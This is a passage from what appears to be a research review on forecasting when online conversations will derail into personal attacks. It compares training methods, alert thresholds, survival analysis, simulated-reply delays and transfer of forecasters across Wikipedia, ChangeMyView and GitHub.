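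The final forecasts depended much more on context. Without it, their scores fell by 5.6 points for DeBERTaV3 and 8.8 for Gemma 2. This is probably because live scoring still counts an alert after the model withdraws it. Suppose the third comment is rude, the fourth is bland and the fifth is an attack. A model that reads only the latest comment will raise an alert at the third and get credit for predicting the attack, even if its estimate drops at the fourth. Without context, Gemma 2 wrongly withdrew its alert before the end in 14.7% of all test conversations, compared with 6.6% when it could also read the earlier comments.

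Models therefore use earlier comments more than live accuracy suggests, but they may use them mainly to track hostility that has already appeared. The drop in the final forecasts doesn't show that models capture how a conversation is developing.

### Present tension and future attacks

Kim and colleagues argue that static training "structurally biases" models towards detecting immediate tension. The only label describes the end of the conversation, so developers train models on the comments just before it. In derailing conversations, tension is often highest there, and a model can do well by learning to recognize it. The model learns little about whether tension will last. They conclude that such models can't account for moments that look tense but pass, for example when somebody explains that an apparently sarcastic remark was sincere.

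The small effect of removing context fits this argument. So do false positive rates of about a third or more, since some civil conversations go through tense moments. Kim and colleagues also report that Gemma 2's estimate fell immediately after 61% of its alerts in one sample of conversations, and after 55% on the test data. This is weaker evidence, because an estimate that has just reached a new high is likely to fall back somewhat whatever the model has learned. No human ratings of tension exist, so Kim and colleagues also had to use the model's own estimates to measure it. The figures therefore aren't independent evidence that the model detects tension.

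Static models raise alerts early, which is the clearest evidence against the argument. A model that could recognize only an imminent attack would raise most of its alerts at the last comment. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found that only 20% of CRAFT's alerts and 17.5% of BERT's came that late on CGA-Wiki. All 13 models that Tran and colleagues trained statically had average horizons of at least 3.3 comments on CGA-Wiki and 3.9 on the large CGA-CMV dataset. Since these conversations are mostly short, many alerts must have come near the start.

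But tension can also start early and last. In the quarrel over the Belgian political crisis, the second comment was already a blunt "No", several comments before the attack. A program that reacted only to bluntness would have triggered there, with a long horizon, but it would also have triggered at blunt remarks in conversations that stayed civil. Early alerts show that static models can do more than recognize the last moment before an attack, but they don't show that the models can tell whether tension will last.

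Researchers could test this by having people rate how tense each comment is, then checking whether models still forecast attacks better than chance from the stages rated calm. CGA-Wiki, where Gemma 2 was right 69% of the time, comes closest to this at present, but its early comments only had to be civil, and a civil comment can be impatient or sarcastic.

The poor results of dynamic training are also some evidence against the argument. If the main problem were that models see only the last stage, showing them earlier stages should help, but Kim and colleagues themselves note that static training works better. This evidence is limited because dynamic training only repeats the conversation's label at each stage, so the model still gets no information about which comment raised the risk.

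The comparisons are also dated, since they all use BERT or graph models built on it. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard may not have tuned the threshold. Tran and colleagues used static training for their larger models because earlier research had favored it. Larger models start with a much better understanding of the text and have less need to memorize examples, so they might gain more from partial conversations.

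Scoring only the final forecast removes the mismatch between training and use, because the model then makes its forecast at the same stage as in training. With this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy rose by less than two points and the model was still wrong about more than a quarter of the conversations, so the mismatch can't be the main reason that forecasts fail. This comparison leaves out the early forecasts, so it can't show how much they might improve with better labels.

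### Why labels for each moment are hard to obtain

One remedy would be to label every stage of a conversation by whether it was heading for an attack, but Tran and colleagues consider such labels difficult or even impossible to obtain because the judgement is so subjective. Only the last stage has a reliable label, since no further comment comes between it and the outcome.

Annotators who know how a conversation ended will tend to find warning signs in the earlier comments. If the ending is hidden, they can only forecast it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, volunteers who read conversations one comment at a time were, after some practice, about as accurate as Gemma 2. A model trained on such forecasts would learn people's mistakes along with their insights.

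A sharp exchange may have no single correct label, because it could lead to an apology on one day and an insult on another. The dataset records only the outcome that occurred. The ideal label would be the probability of derailment, but nobody can rerun a conversation many times to measure it.

Annotators could more easily rate how tense a comment is now. Those ratings would help test Kim and colleagues' argument, but a model trained on them alone would be another detector. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil mention that the present yes-or-no labels are also limited because they don't record what happens after an attack. The conversation may get back on track, or there may be a second attack later.

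### Predicting when an attack will come

The datasets also record where in a conversation the attack occurs, which the yes-or-no label leaves out. *Survival text regression for time-to-event prediction in conversations* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) used this position to predict how many comments remained before an attack. Its methods come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

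Let T be the number of comments until the attack. The survival function gives the probability that the conversation lasts longer than t comments without one:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The probability of an attack within the next t comments is 1 − S(t). A single model can therefore estimate the risk of an attack both in the next comment and over the next five, whereas static training does not distinguish between them.

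Survival analysis also treats civil conversations differently. Some patients leave a medical study while still alive, so the researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Such cases are called censored. Similarly, a civil conversation of eight comments had no attack in those eight, but nobody knows what would have happened in a ninth. Suppose one conversation has an attack in its eighth comment and another ends after eight civil comments. The training answers are then:

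| Comments read | Attack in the eighth comment | Civil, eight comments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Attack in 3 comments | No attack in the next 3 |
| 6 | Attack in 2 comments | No attack in the next 2 |
| 7 | Attack in 1 comment | No attack in the next 1 |

These answers change as the attack gets closer, unlike the repeated label in dynamic training. Censoring also removes the need for the large number that Yuan and Singh invented to stand for "never".

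De Kock and Vlachos used 3,466 conversations from the Conversations Gone Awry data, 1,569 of them with attacks, and made no predictions before the fifth comment. Their programs did not read the text as a language model would. They worked from measurements such as politeness, positive and negative words, the time between comments, and who had replied to whom. In the simplest survival model, known as the Cox model, the risk at time t is

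h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk shared by all conversations, x₁, x₂, … are the measurements, and the weights θ₁, θ₂, … determine how much each measurement raises or lowers the risk. The best-performing program, DeepHit, is a neural network that gives a separate probability for each possible number of remaining comments, so it doesn't assume that the measurements multiply a shared baseline.

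The programs were moderately good at predicting in which of two conversations an attack would come sooner. De Kock and Vlachos measured this with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of conversations that a program puts in the right order. DeepHit scored 0.627 and the Cox model 0.605, compared with 0.497 for ordinary linear regression and 0.5 for guessing. When there was an attack, DeepHit's predicted time was off by 1.40 comments on average, compared with 1.59 for predicting the same time for every conversation.

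DeepHit was worse at predicting whether an attack would happen at all. Given one conversation with an attack and one without, it predicted an earlier attack for the one that had an attack 57.75% of the time. De Kock and Vlachos mention the 64.9% accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' best program for comparison, but that program had a different task, which was to choose between matched conversations. A fairer test of time-to-event methods would combine them with a language model that processes the whole text. Yuan and Singh's model, which includes a countdown to the attack, comes closest to this combination.

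DeepHit also assumes that censoring happens at random, which is doubtful for conversations. People sometimes leave because they sense a quarrel coming, and moderators may step in at the same point. Such a conversation ends when the risk is at its highest, but the model learns from it as though the participants had run out of things to say.

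## When to raise an alert: thresholds, false alarms and recovery

A forecaster produces a new estimate after every comment, but a moderator needs one decision about whether to look at the conversation. Under the usual rule, a system with threshold T forecasts derailment for a conversation whose last comment is uₙ if

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ₋₁) > T

A single high estimate settles the matter, whatever the estimates before and after it.

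### One crossing or an average

Kim and colleagues report Gemma 2's estimates for two ChangeMyView conversations that show how much this rule leaves out. One is about whether calling Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships "creepy" amounts to policing his dating life, and the other is about whether people can understand the Christian God.

| Comment | DiCaprio, stayed civil | God, sixth comment removed for hostility |
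|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A threshold of 0.6 is consistent with the alerts that Kim and colleagues describe. At that threshold, Gemma 2 raises an alert at the third comment of both conversations, giving one false positive and one true positive. In the first conversation, the third commenter pointedly asks what the other person's opinion is, and later explains that the question was sincere. In the second, the third commenter complains that another person's profane reply contributes nothing.

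The horizon is the number of comments from the first alert to the attack. If the alert comes at comment k and the attack is comment n, the horizon is n − k, so an alert at the last possible moment has a horizon of 1. In the argument about God, the alert comes at comment 3 and the attack is comment 6, so the horizon is 3. Researchers average the horizon over only the attacks that a system forecast correctly. A system can therefore have a longer average horizon if it misses the attacks that give little warning.

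An early alert leaves more time to act, but the evidence improves as a conversation goes on. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* tested models at each of the last five points before an attack or the end of a civil conversation. All the models got better at telling the two kinds of conversation apart as the attack or the end approached.

The same paper proposes averaging the estimates over time, so that one odd estimate near the start can't condemn a conversation that otherwise looks calm:

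(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋₁) / (n − 1) > T

The average needs its own threshold because it is usually lower than the maximum. Averaging wouldn't help with the two conversations above. The civil one averages 0.57 and the other 0.52, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the civil conversation. But Kim and colleagues picked these conversations to illustrate a different method, and two examples can't show how averaging performs in general.

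*Leveraging Speech Acts* reports mixed results for the single-crossing rule and averaging. For RoBERTa-large, the single-crossing rule scored slightly higher than averaging on all three datasets, with 66.2% against 65.1% on ChangeMyView, 62.1% against 61.8% on Wikipedia, and 72.3% against 71.1% on GitHub. These scores are macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for derailing and civil conversations, averaged over training sets of different sizes. For a second model, which had also learned to recognize speech acts (what a comment does, such as criticizing or conceding), averaging helped on Wikipedia and GitHub but not on ChangeMyView.

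Averaging is also less practical for live use, because the formula covers the whole conversation and is therefore suited to grading forecasters after the event. A live system could use the average so far, but a long friendly opening would then keep the average low when trouble began. According to the paper, the single-crossing rule may still suit moderators who want one warning per conversation.

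### Withdrawing an alert

In both of the conversations above, Gemma 2's estimate dropped back below 0.6 and stayed there. Tran and colleagues call this forecast recovery. A recovery happens when a system triggers at some point but its final estimate is below the threshold. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if an attack follows. The recovery score is

recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / number of conversations

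The DiCaprio conversation counts as a correct recovery and the argument about God as an incorrect one, so the pair scores zero. The score is the same whether the estimate fell because people calmed down or because the system corrected its misreading of an earlier comment.

The recovery score is the accuracy of the final forecasts minus the accuracy under the single-crossing rule, because the two methods differ only in how they treat withdrawn alerts.

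On the large ChangeMyView dataset, CRAFT had the best recovery score of the 13 models in the benchmark, at 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for Mistral and 1.8 for Gemma 2. But CRAFT raised many more false alarms to begin with, so it had more to withdraw. Since half of the conversations stayed civil, the published rates also give the share of each kind of alert that a model withdrew:

| Model | False alarms withdrawn | Correct alerts withdrawn |
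|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49% | 17% |

By this measure, CRAFT is the worst of the three. Mistral scores better than Gemma 2 because it keeps more of its correct alerts, and Tran and colleagues suggest that Mistral may be the better choice for tools that people use during a conversation.

The value of recovery depends on what happens after an alert. Withdrawing the alert saves no time if a moderator has already read the conversation. Withdrawing it is more useful in a display that keeps changing. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) describes a browser tool that warns people who are about to reply when CRAFT's estimate is above 0.55. The warning is a deeper red when the estimate is higher.

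### How people decide when to raise an alert

Avoiding a false alarm is better than withdrawing one. Kim and colleagues studied how people avoid them by turning forecasting into a game. Nine university students read ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time. After each comment, they could reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would go awry. They scored points by guessing before an attack appeared, or by reaching the end of a civil conversation without guessing.

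After four practice conversations, each student played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. Students learned after each conversation whether they had been right, and they could compare their scores between rounds. The second round wasn't easier than the first because both used the same 84 conversations, which the researchers reassigned so that nobody saw the same one twice.

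| | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first round | 24.4% | 48.9% | 62.2% |
| Students, second round | 15.6% | 55.6% | 70.0% |

The last accuracy figure can be calculated from the other two figures, because half the conversations derailed. Gemma 2 had similar accuracy on the same conversations, but its false positive rate was 36.2%, more than twice the students' rate in the second round. The students missed more attacks than Gemma 2 and tended to raise alerts later.

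Each round included only 45 readings of civil conversations, and the students raised 11 false alarms in the first round and 7 in the second. Their underlying false positive rate in the second round could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. Even 29% is below Gemma 2's rate, so the difference between the students and the model is probably real. The improvement between rounds is less certain, since it amounts to seven more correct answers out of 90.

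Kim and colleagues tested whether people raise fewer false alarms because they wait for more tension. They compared Gemma 2's estimates at the moments when students raised an alert with its estimates when the model did. The averages were 0.61 for the students' alerts and 0.72 for the model's, so the students weren't applying a higher threshold to the same estimates. They could still have been applying a high threshold to their own estimates. For example, a student might notice contempt in a comment that Gemma 2 rated 0.5. The student would then seem to have raised an alert at low tension, despite finding the comment very tense.

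Kim and colleagues propose that people hold back from raising an alert when they expect tension to pass. Gemma 2's estimate fell after 61% of its own alerts but only 24% of the students' alerts. This comparison exaggerates the students' foresight, because Gemma 2 raises alerts when its estimate peaks, and the estimate tends to fall after a peak anyway.

A fairer comparison uses only moments when Gemma 2 raised a false alarm. In those cases, its estimate fell 71.6% of the time overall and 78.6% of the time when a student had chosen to keep reading. The difference is in the same direction, but seven percentage points in so small a sample could easily be chance. The experiment shows that people can be about as accurate as the model with far fewer false alarms, but not how they do it.

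### Waiting when a calm reply seems likely

Kim and colleagues then built a system that delays some alerts. It leaves Gemma 2's estimates alone and changes only the decision about when to trigger:

1. If Gemma 2's estimate is at or below the threshold, the system does nothing, as before.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, a second model writes ten possible next comments. This model is Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers trained on ChangeMyView conversations.
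3. Gemma 2 estimates the risk again after each of the ten. A simulated comment counts as calm if it brings the estimate down to the threshold or below.
4. If more than seven of the ten are calm, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it triggers.

If cₖ is the number of calm simulations after comment k, the system triggers when

pₖ > T and cₖ ≤ 7

If the system waits, it repeats the same steps after the next comment and can still raise an alert then if the actual reply keeps the estimate high.

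In the DiCaprio conversation, nine of the ten simulated replies to the third comment were calm. The system waited, the estimate fell to 0.50, and the system correctly never raised an alert. In the argument about God, nine of the ten simulated replies were also calm, and the other described somebody as "simply unreasonable". The system waited again, and the estimate fell to 0.47. But the real reply reworded the earlier comment and ended "There, that better?", and none of the simulations had contained that kind of sarcasm. The estimate never returned to the threshold, so the system missed the attack. It had correctly predicted that the next comment would lower Gemma 2's estimate, but it simulated only one comment ahead, and that estimate may have given the sarcasm too little weight.

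The next table gives the results on the large ChangeMyView dataset, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 alone | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2, waiting if replies look calm | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2, waiting at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2, higher threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% | 3.7 |

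Waiting lowered the false positive rate by 7.6 points and recall by 7.7. Half the conversations derailed and half stayed civil, so the two changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. The horizon barely changed, so the system gave about as much notice as before of the attacks it still caught.

To test whether the content of the simulated replies matters, the researchers had the system delay alerts at random, as often as the full method had on the training data. Recall fell almost as far as with the full method, but the false positive rate fell only about half as far, so the simulations help identify which alerts to delay. The researchers also tried waiting when five separately trained copies of Gemma 2 disagreed, which left the false positive rate almost unchanged at 33.2%.

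Kim and colleagues also compared the simulations with raising the threshold. They searched the test data for the threshold that would lower Gemma 2's false positive rate to the same 26.7%. This search would be impossible in practice, so it favors the threshold method. Raising the threshold still reduced recall by more, 9.3 points compared with 7.7 for the simulations. But the difference is small, so most of the reduction in false alarms is available without simulating anything.

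The simulations have a small but fairly consistent advantage over a threshold. Kim and colleagues varied the number of calm replies that the system tolerates before it waits, from one to nine, and compared each version with a threshold that gave about the same false positive rate. In every comparison, recall was 0.6 to 2.5 points higher with the simulations.

Moderators could use the same setting to choose how cautious the system is about raising alerts. If it holds off whenever more than one simulated reply is calm, the false positive rate falls to 16.8%, close to the students' rate in the second round. Recall is then 51.3% and accuracy 67.2%, compared with 55.6% and 70.0% for the students. The students may have been better at choosing which alerts to drop, but with 45 derailing conversations per round, the difference could easily be due to chance.

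The method did not work as well on Wikipedia. The false positive rate fell only from 36.7% to 35.3%, while recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6%. An ideal threshold gave a lower false positive rate (33.5%) and higher recall (72.6%). Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the shortage of quarrels in CGA-Wiki that cool down.

In one conversation, an editor added a section about Kepler's third law to an article, and a colleague questioned whether it was useful or even correct. The colleague then deleted the section and hoped this wouldn't seem confrontational. By then, Gemma 2's estimate had risen from 0.02 to 0.53, enough for an alert at the threshold used on this dataset. All ten simulated replies were calm, and the editor's real reply accepted part of the criticism and disputed the rest.

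On ChangeMyView, the estimate fell after 83.5% of the alerts that the system delayed, compared with 55.3% of all Gemma 2's alerts. Using a version that delays alerts more readily, Kim and colleagues also compared the wording of the real replies. Replies after a delayed alert more often contained phrases such as "would argue that" and "even if you", while "people like you" and "not sure why you" were more typical where the system had raised the alert. *Conversations Gone Awry* reports a similar contrast between hedging and sentences aimed at "you", but in the opening comments.

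A system could also raise an alert before its estimate reaches the threshold if most of the simulated replies are hostile. Kim and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. They also suggest simulating several comments ahead, which might have predicted the attack in the argument about God. The computation needed grows quickly with each further comment, because ten replies to each of ten replies already makes a hundred.

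### False alarms when derailment is rare

All these results come from balanced data. Most conversations on a live forum stay civil, so there are many more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 conversations derail. Gemma 2 alone would catch 76.1% of the 50, or about 38, and raise false alarms in 34.3% of the other 950, or about 326.

| | Attacks forecast | False alarms | Justified alerts |
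|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 alone | 38 | 326 | 10% |
| Gemma 2, waiting if replies look calm | 34 | 254 | 12% |
| Students, second round | 28 | 148 | 16% |

Waiting would spare moderators about 72 false alarms but cause them to miss about four attacks. Even then, they would read more than seven harmless conversations for each one that was going to derail. Alerts based on the students' judgement would also be mostly false alarms.

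If r is the share of conversations that derail, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = rR / (rR + (1 − r)F)

If 5% of conversations derail and the model detects 68.4% of those, its false positive rate would have to fall to 3.6% for half of its alerts to be correct. That is less than a seventh of the rate Kim and colleagues achieved.

Waiting left accuracy unchanged on balanced data, but in this example, where derailment is rare, it raises accuracy from 66% to 73% because avoiding false alarms counts for much more. Accuracy is still a poor measure, since a system that never raised an alert would be right 95% of the time.

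Tran and colleagues chose thresholds for the best accuracy on balanced data. In a forum where 5% of conversations derail, using such thresholds means accepting up to 19 extra false alarms to catch one more attack, because 950 of every 1,000 conversations don't derail and 50 do. Waiting involves almost exactly the same tradeoff, avoiding about 19 false alarms for each additional attack missed. It would therefore suit a team that thinks 19 unnecessary checks are too many for catching one attack. A team willing to make that many checks would do better to keep the original rule, or even lower the threshold.

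### How often conversations really derail

The true rate is hard to find because researchers have usually counted comments or whole discussions instead of single chains of replies. The closest figures for ChangeMyView come from *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019). Between 2013 and March 2018, moderators removed 22,788 of about 4.2 million comments, or 0.55%. They removed at least one comment in 8,463 of 73,047 discussions, or 11.6%.

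Neither figure is a derailment rate. A discussion here means a post and everything beneath it, about 57 comments on average, while the conversations in CGA-CMV are single chains of replies. If removals were spread evenly, about 3% of six-comment chains would contain one. That estimate is too high for derailment because the removals include jokes and other violations unrelated to hostility. But the data also cover two years before moderators began removing comments in 2015, which lowers the estimate.

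Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that 0.8% of Wikipedia talk-page comments in 2015 were personal attacks. The attacks were clustered. Among comments immediately before or after an attack on the same page, 15.6% were also attacks, compared with 0.7% of those next to a harmless comment. If attacks were spread evenly, about 4% of five-comment conversations would contain one. Clustering lowers that share, and some of the affected conversations begin with an attack, so there is nothing to forecast in them.

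Counting attacks that moderators leave up raises the derailment rate, perhaps to 15% of six-comment conversations, based on Park and colleagues' estimates for large subreddits. The right rate to use depends partly on whether a forum wants to forecast removals or all attacks. With the waiting rule, about 7% of alerts would be justified if 3% of conversations derailed, and about 31% if 15% did.

Rates also vary with the platform and the length of the conversation. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* analyzes about 500 million comments and finds more toxic speech in longer conversations. Its toxicity figure is 0.13 for Gab, a social network, and 0.04 for Facebook discussions of vaccines. These figures describe toxicity in general, not personal attacks, but they suggest that a derailment rate measured on one platform may be badly wrong for another.

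The false positive rates are uncertain too. Because of the matching in CGA-CMV, many of its civil conversations are heated arguments about divisive subjects, which are probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary exchanges. A live forum also has many brief, friendly conversations, and Gemma 2 might raise far fewer false alarms in those, so the 326 in the example could be much too high.

A forum could measure both rates by running a forecaster on all its conversations for a few weeks without showing anyone the alerts. Moderators would then have to check a sample of them for attacks that nobody had removed. Until someone does this, the precision of a live forecaster remains a guess, and a threshold chosen on balanced data may be far from the one moderators need.

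## Transfer from one community to another

Small forums rarely have thousands of labeled conversations, so they would need a forecaster trained elsewhere. The published accuracies of CRAFT, BERT and Gemma 2 come from tests on the same forum they were trained on. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan explain that they used only Wikipedia and ChangeMyView because so few datasets have derailment labels. Data from GitHub now allow a test on a third forum, with different language and rules.

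### How conversations turn toxic on GitHub

For *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*, Imran, Zita and colleagues started with 404 threads about bugs and proposed changes, all locked by moderators as "too heated", "spam" or "off-topic". Earlier researchers had marked the uncivil comments. The team used GPT-4o to identify which of these were toxic, and two team members checked every comment it flagged. After leaving out threads that opened with a toxic comment, they had 175 threads.

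They then sampled about four other threads from the same projects for each toxic one. Of these, 27 were also toxic, which brought the totals to 202 derailed conversations and 696 civil ones. The event to forecast is broader than on Wikipedia, because a toxic comment may insult software without attacking anyone in the conversation.

In 127 of the 202 derailed threads, an uncivil comment came before the first toxic one. The other 75 turned toxic without an earlier uncivil comment. These uncivil comments most often expressed bitter frustration (45%), as in "No answer, no reaction, what kind of support is that", or impatience (18%). The most common triggers were software that didn't work (31%), technical disagreements (25%) and misunderstandings (23%). The toxic comment followed within eight hours in 58% of cases.

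Some of the signs resemble those from Wikipedia, where direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were associated with later attacks. On GitHub, 66% of warning comments contained "you" or a related word, compared with 41% of all comments, and 55% contained a question word, compared with 40%. But the Wikipedia signs come from the opening of conversations that were still civil, whereas Imran and colleagues selected their comments for being uncivil. The warning comments also contained more of every other kind of word in the comparison, including negations and words like "because", so they may just have been longer.

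Participants' roles were more informative on GitHub than on Wikipedia. On GitHub, people who had never contributed to the project started 76% of the toxic threads but only 52% of the civil ones. On Wikipedia, editors' experience and anonymity predicted derailment only slightly better than guessing.

### Forecasting from summaries on GitHub

Imran and colleagues adapted Hua and colleagues' method of summarizing how people treat one another in a conversation. Llama 3.1 70B summarized each conversation, then estimated the probability of toxicity from the summary alone. The best F1 score with this method was 0.70, compared with 0.39 for CRAFT.

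That test left out the 75 threads that derailed abruptly, without a warning comment. Llama flagged 83 of the other 127 derailed threads and raised 26 false alarms. If the test had included the 75 abrupt cases and Llama had missed them all, its F1 would have been 0.53.

A follow-up from December 2025, *Toxicity Ahead*, uses 159 derailed and 207 civil threads. In the first prompt, the language model is instructed to ignore the technical content, identify each person's aims and tactics, track changes in tone, look for triggers of tension, and write a summary. In the second, it is instructed to estimate the probability of derailment. The table gives each language model's results at two thresholds, CRAFT's best result, and the score from always predicting derailment.

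| Method | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B with summaries | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B with summaries | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with summaries | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with summaries | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| CRAFT | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Always predicting derailment | – | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

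CRAFT did slightly worse than a program that flags every conversation. The researchers don't state which conversations they trained it on. If they used the version trained on Wikipedia or Reddit, its failure shows that it transferred poorly to GitHub, but is little evidence of how well CRAFT could do if it were trained on GitHub data.

Qwen scored an impressive 0.90, but on an easier task than live forecasting. It made one forecast per thread, just before the first toxic comment, and the researchers had again excluded threads that turned toxic suddenly. They found only 34 such threads among the 198 toxic ones, although most of the threads were the same as before. This time they also counted subtler warnings, such as the overly polite "I'm terribly sorry, but". Whether a thread counts as giving a warning therefore depends partly on how the annotators define one.

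The civil threads may also have been easy to recognize from their endings, as when a bug report ends with a fix. In the earlier study, five of Llama's 26 false alarms came from final comments announcing that a thread was closed or locked, so the model's input evidently included the ends of civil threads.

The method still worked fairly well on a second GitHub dataset, with 65 toxic and 243 civil threads from 2012 to 2018. Qwen's F1 was 0.80, again at a threshold of 0.3. Toxic threads are rarer in this dataset, which alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.86 if Qwen had made errors at the same rates as before. The rest of the drop came from more errors, mainly false alarms. Llama's best threshold was 0.5 on this dataset instead of 0.3. The researchers did not run CRAFT on these threads, and they warn that the language models may have seen public GitHub threads in training.

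### Speech acts as extra training labels

Speech acts, such as criticizing or apologizing, may carry over between forums better than vocabulary does, because people on GitHub and Wikipedia criticize one another in very different words. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (August 2026), Yuan, De Kock and Leckie tested whether a forecaster that learns to recognize speech acts transfers better to a new forum.

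The researchers listed 50 speech acts, plus "other", and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, label every sentence in the training conversations. A sentence can have several labels, and a comment gets all the labels of its sentences. They instructed the model to label how listeners would probably take a sentence, not its literal meaning, so a sarcastic "Yeah, you're right" counts as disagreeing and criticizing. As a check, one researcher labeled 85 sentences. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53 for the 51 labels and 0.88 when the labels were merged into five broad categories.

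Both of the forecasters they built use RoBERTa-large to encode each comment and a small transformer to combine the comments. The parallel model has two separate outputs, one for the speech acts in each comment and one for the risk of derailment. It first learns speech acts alone, then both tasks together, with the loss

L = L(derailment) + 0.1 × L(speech acts)

The sequential model has to forecast from its own estimates of the speech acts, so it relies less on the forum's particular words. Neither model needs gpt-oss-120b after training, which matters for live use because labeling one comment took about seven seconds.

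### Rankings and thresholds in a new forum

Yuan, De Kock and Leckie trained these models and an ordinary text model, RoBERTa-large, on each of the three forums and tested them on the other two. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks derailing conversations above civil ones across all thresholds. Chance is 50 on Wikipedia and ChangeMyView but 23.3 on GitHub, where fewer conversations derail. Macro-F1 depends on a single threshold, which the researchers chose on the training forum. Each cell below gives AUPRC, then macro-F1.

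| Trained on → tested on | Text model | Parallel model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia → ChangeMyView | 61.1 / 49.1 | 62.5 / 51.2 | 59.9 / 46.9 |
| ChangeMyView → Wikipedia | 65.9 / 61.0 | 67.1 / 61.5 | 65.3 / 59.8 |
| Wikipedia → GitHub | 41.6 / 59.1 | 54.2 / 62.9 | 56.6 / 65.5 |
| ChangeMyView → GitHub | 42.9 / 58.8 | 48.4 / 60.4 | 53.1 / 64.2 |
| GitHub → Wikipedia | 59.1 / 46.0 | 66.5 / 50.7 | 60.2 / 56.7 |
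| GitHub → ChangeMyView | 56.3 / 34.5 | 57.6 / 34.2 | 56.0 / 34.9 |

These scores are averages over training sets of different sizes, from 300 conversations up to a maximum of about 500 for GitHub, 2,500 for Wikipedia and 11,802 for ChangeMyView. Rows with different training forums are therefore not strictly comparable. The next table gives the text model's results for exactly 300 training conversations, which allow a fairer comparison.

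| Tested on | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on ChangeMyView | Trained on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62.3 / 61.6 | 63.1 / 58.5 | 58.6 / 44.6 |
| ChangeMyView | 59.8 / 51.9 | 62.5 / 62.2 | 55.5 / 34.7 |
| GitHub | 36.3 / 55.1 | 37.1 / 54.0 | 52.7 / 69.2 |

On ChangeMyView, the text model trained on Wikipedia ranked conversations nearly as well as the one trained locally (59.8 compared with 62.5). But its macro-F1 was only 51.9, compared with 62.2 for the local model and about 50 for guessing. In all six transfers, the ranking score kept a larger share of its margin over chance than macro-F1 did.

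A shift in the model's estimates could produce this pattern. Suppose civil conversations score about 0.2 on Wikipedia and derailing ones about 0.5, but the scores on ChangeMyView are 0.5 and 0.7 because people argue more bluntly there. A threshold of 0.35 would work on Wikipedia but flag everything on ChangeMyView, even though the model still ranks the conversations correctly. When moved from GitHub to ChangeMyView, the text model had a macro-F1 of 34.7, close to the 33.3 that a program would get by always giving the same answer.

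A new forum might therefore reuse an existing model and use its own conversations only to choose the threshold. That should take fewer labels than training a model, but the paper has no results for this approach. A new threshold also can't fix a poor ranking, and the text model's ranking got much worse on GitHub.

Speech acts helped most on GitHub, where the sequential model trained on Wikipedia scored 56.6 for ranking, 15 points above the text model. However, these scores come from averaging a model's estimates over the whole conversation. Under the usual rule, where one high estimate triggers an alert, the best speech-act model led by only 6 points when trained on Wikipedia and by less than 1 when trained on ChangeMyView. The text model also caught up on ChangeMyView when it was trained on all 11,802 conversations from that community.

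### Vocabulary, norms and labels

A forecaster may lose accuracy in a new forum because people there use different words or tolerate different behavior, or because researchers labeled the conversations differently. All three differ between Wikipedia, ChangeMyView and GitHub, so these experiments can only partly separate their effects.

The evidence is strongest for vocabulary. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie compared the forums' word frequencies and the meanings of their comments, and found that GitHub differed most from the other two. *Toxicity Ahead* notes that words such as "kill" and "dump" are ordinary technical terms on GitHub. When both models were trained and tested on GitHub, the sequential model was slightly worse than the text model (54.8 compared with 57.2 for ranking), but it was much better on GitHub when both were trained on another forum. Relying less on exact words therefore seems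 to help specifically with transfer.

The parallel model's results are weaker evidence about transfer. With 300 training conversations, it beat the text model on GitHub by 13 points when trained on Wikipedia and by 12 points when trained on GitHub itself, so its advantage on GitHub probably comes mainly from making better use of a small training set.

The text model's ranking performance did not drop when it was moved from ChangeMyView to Wikipedia, but it fell by 2.7 points in the opposite direction. Vocabulary doesn't easily explain this difference, because the distance between the two vocabularies is the same in both directions. However, one forum's language could still cover the other's better than the other way around.

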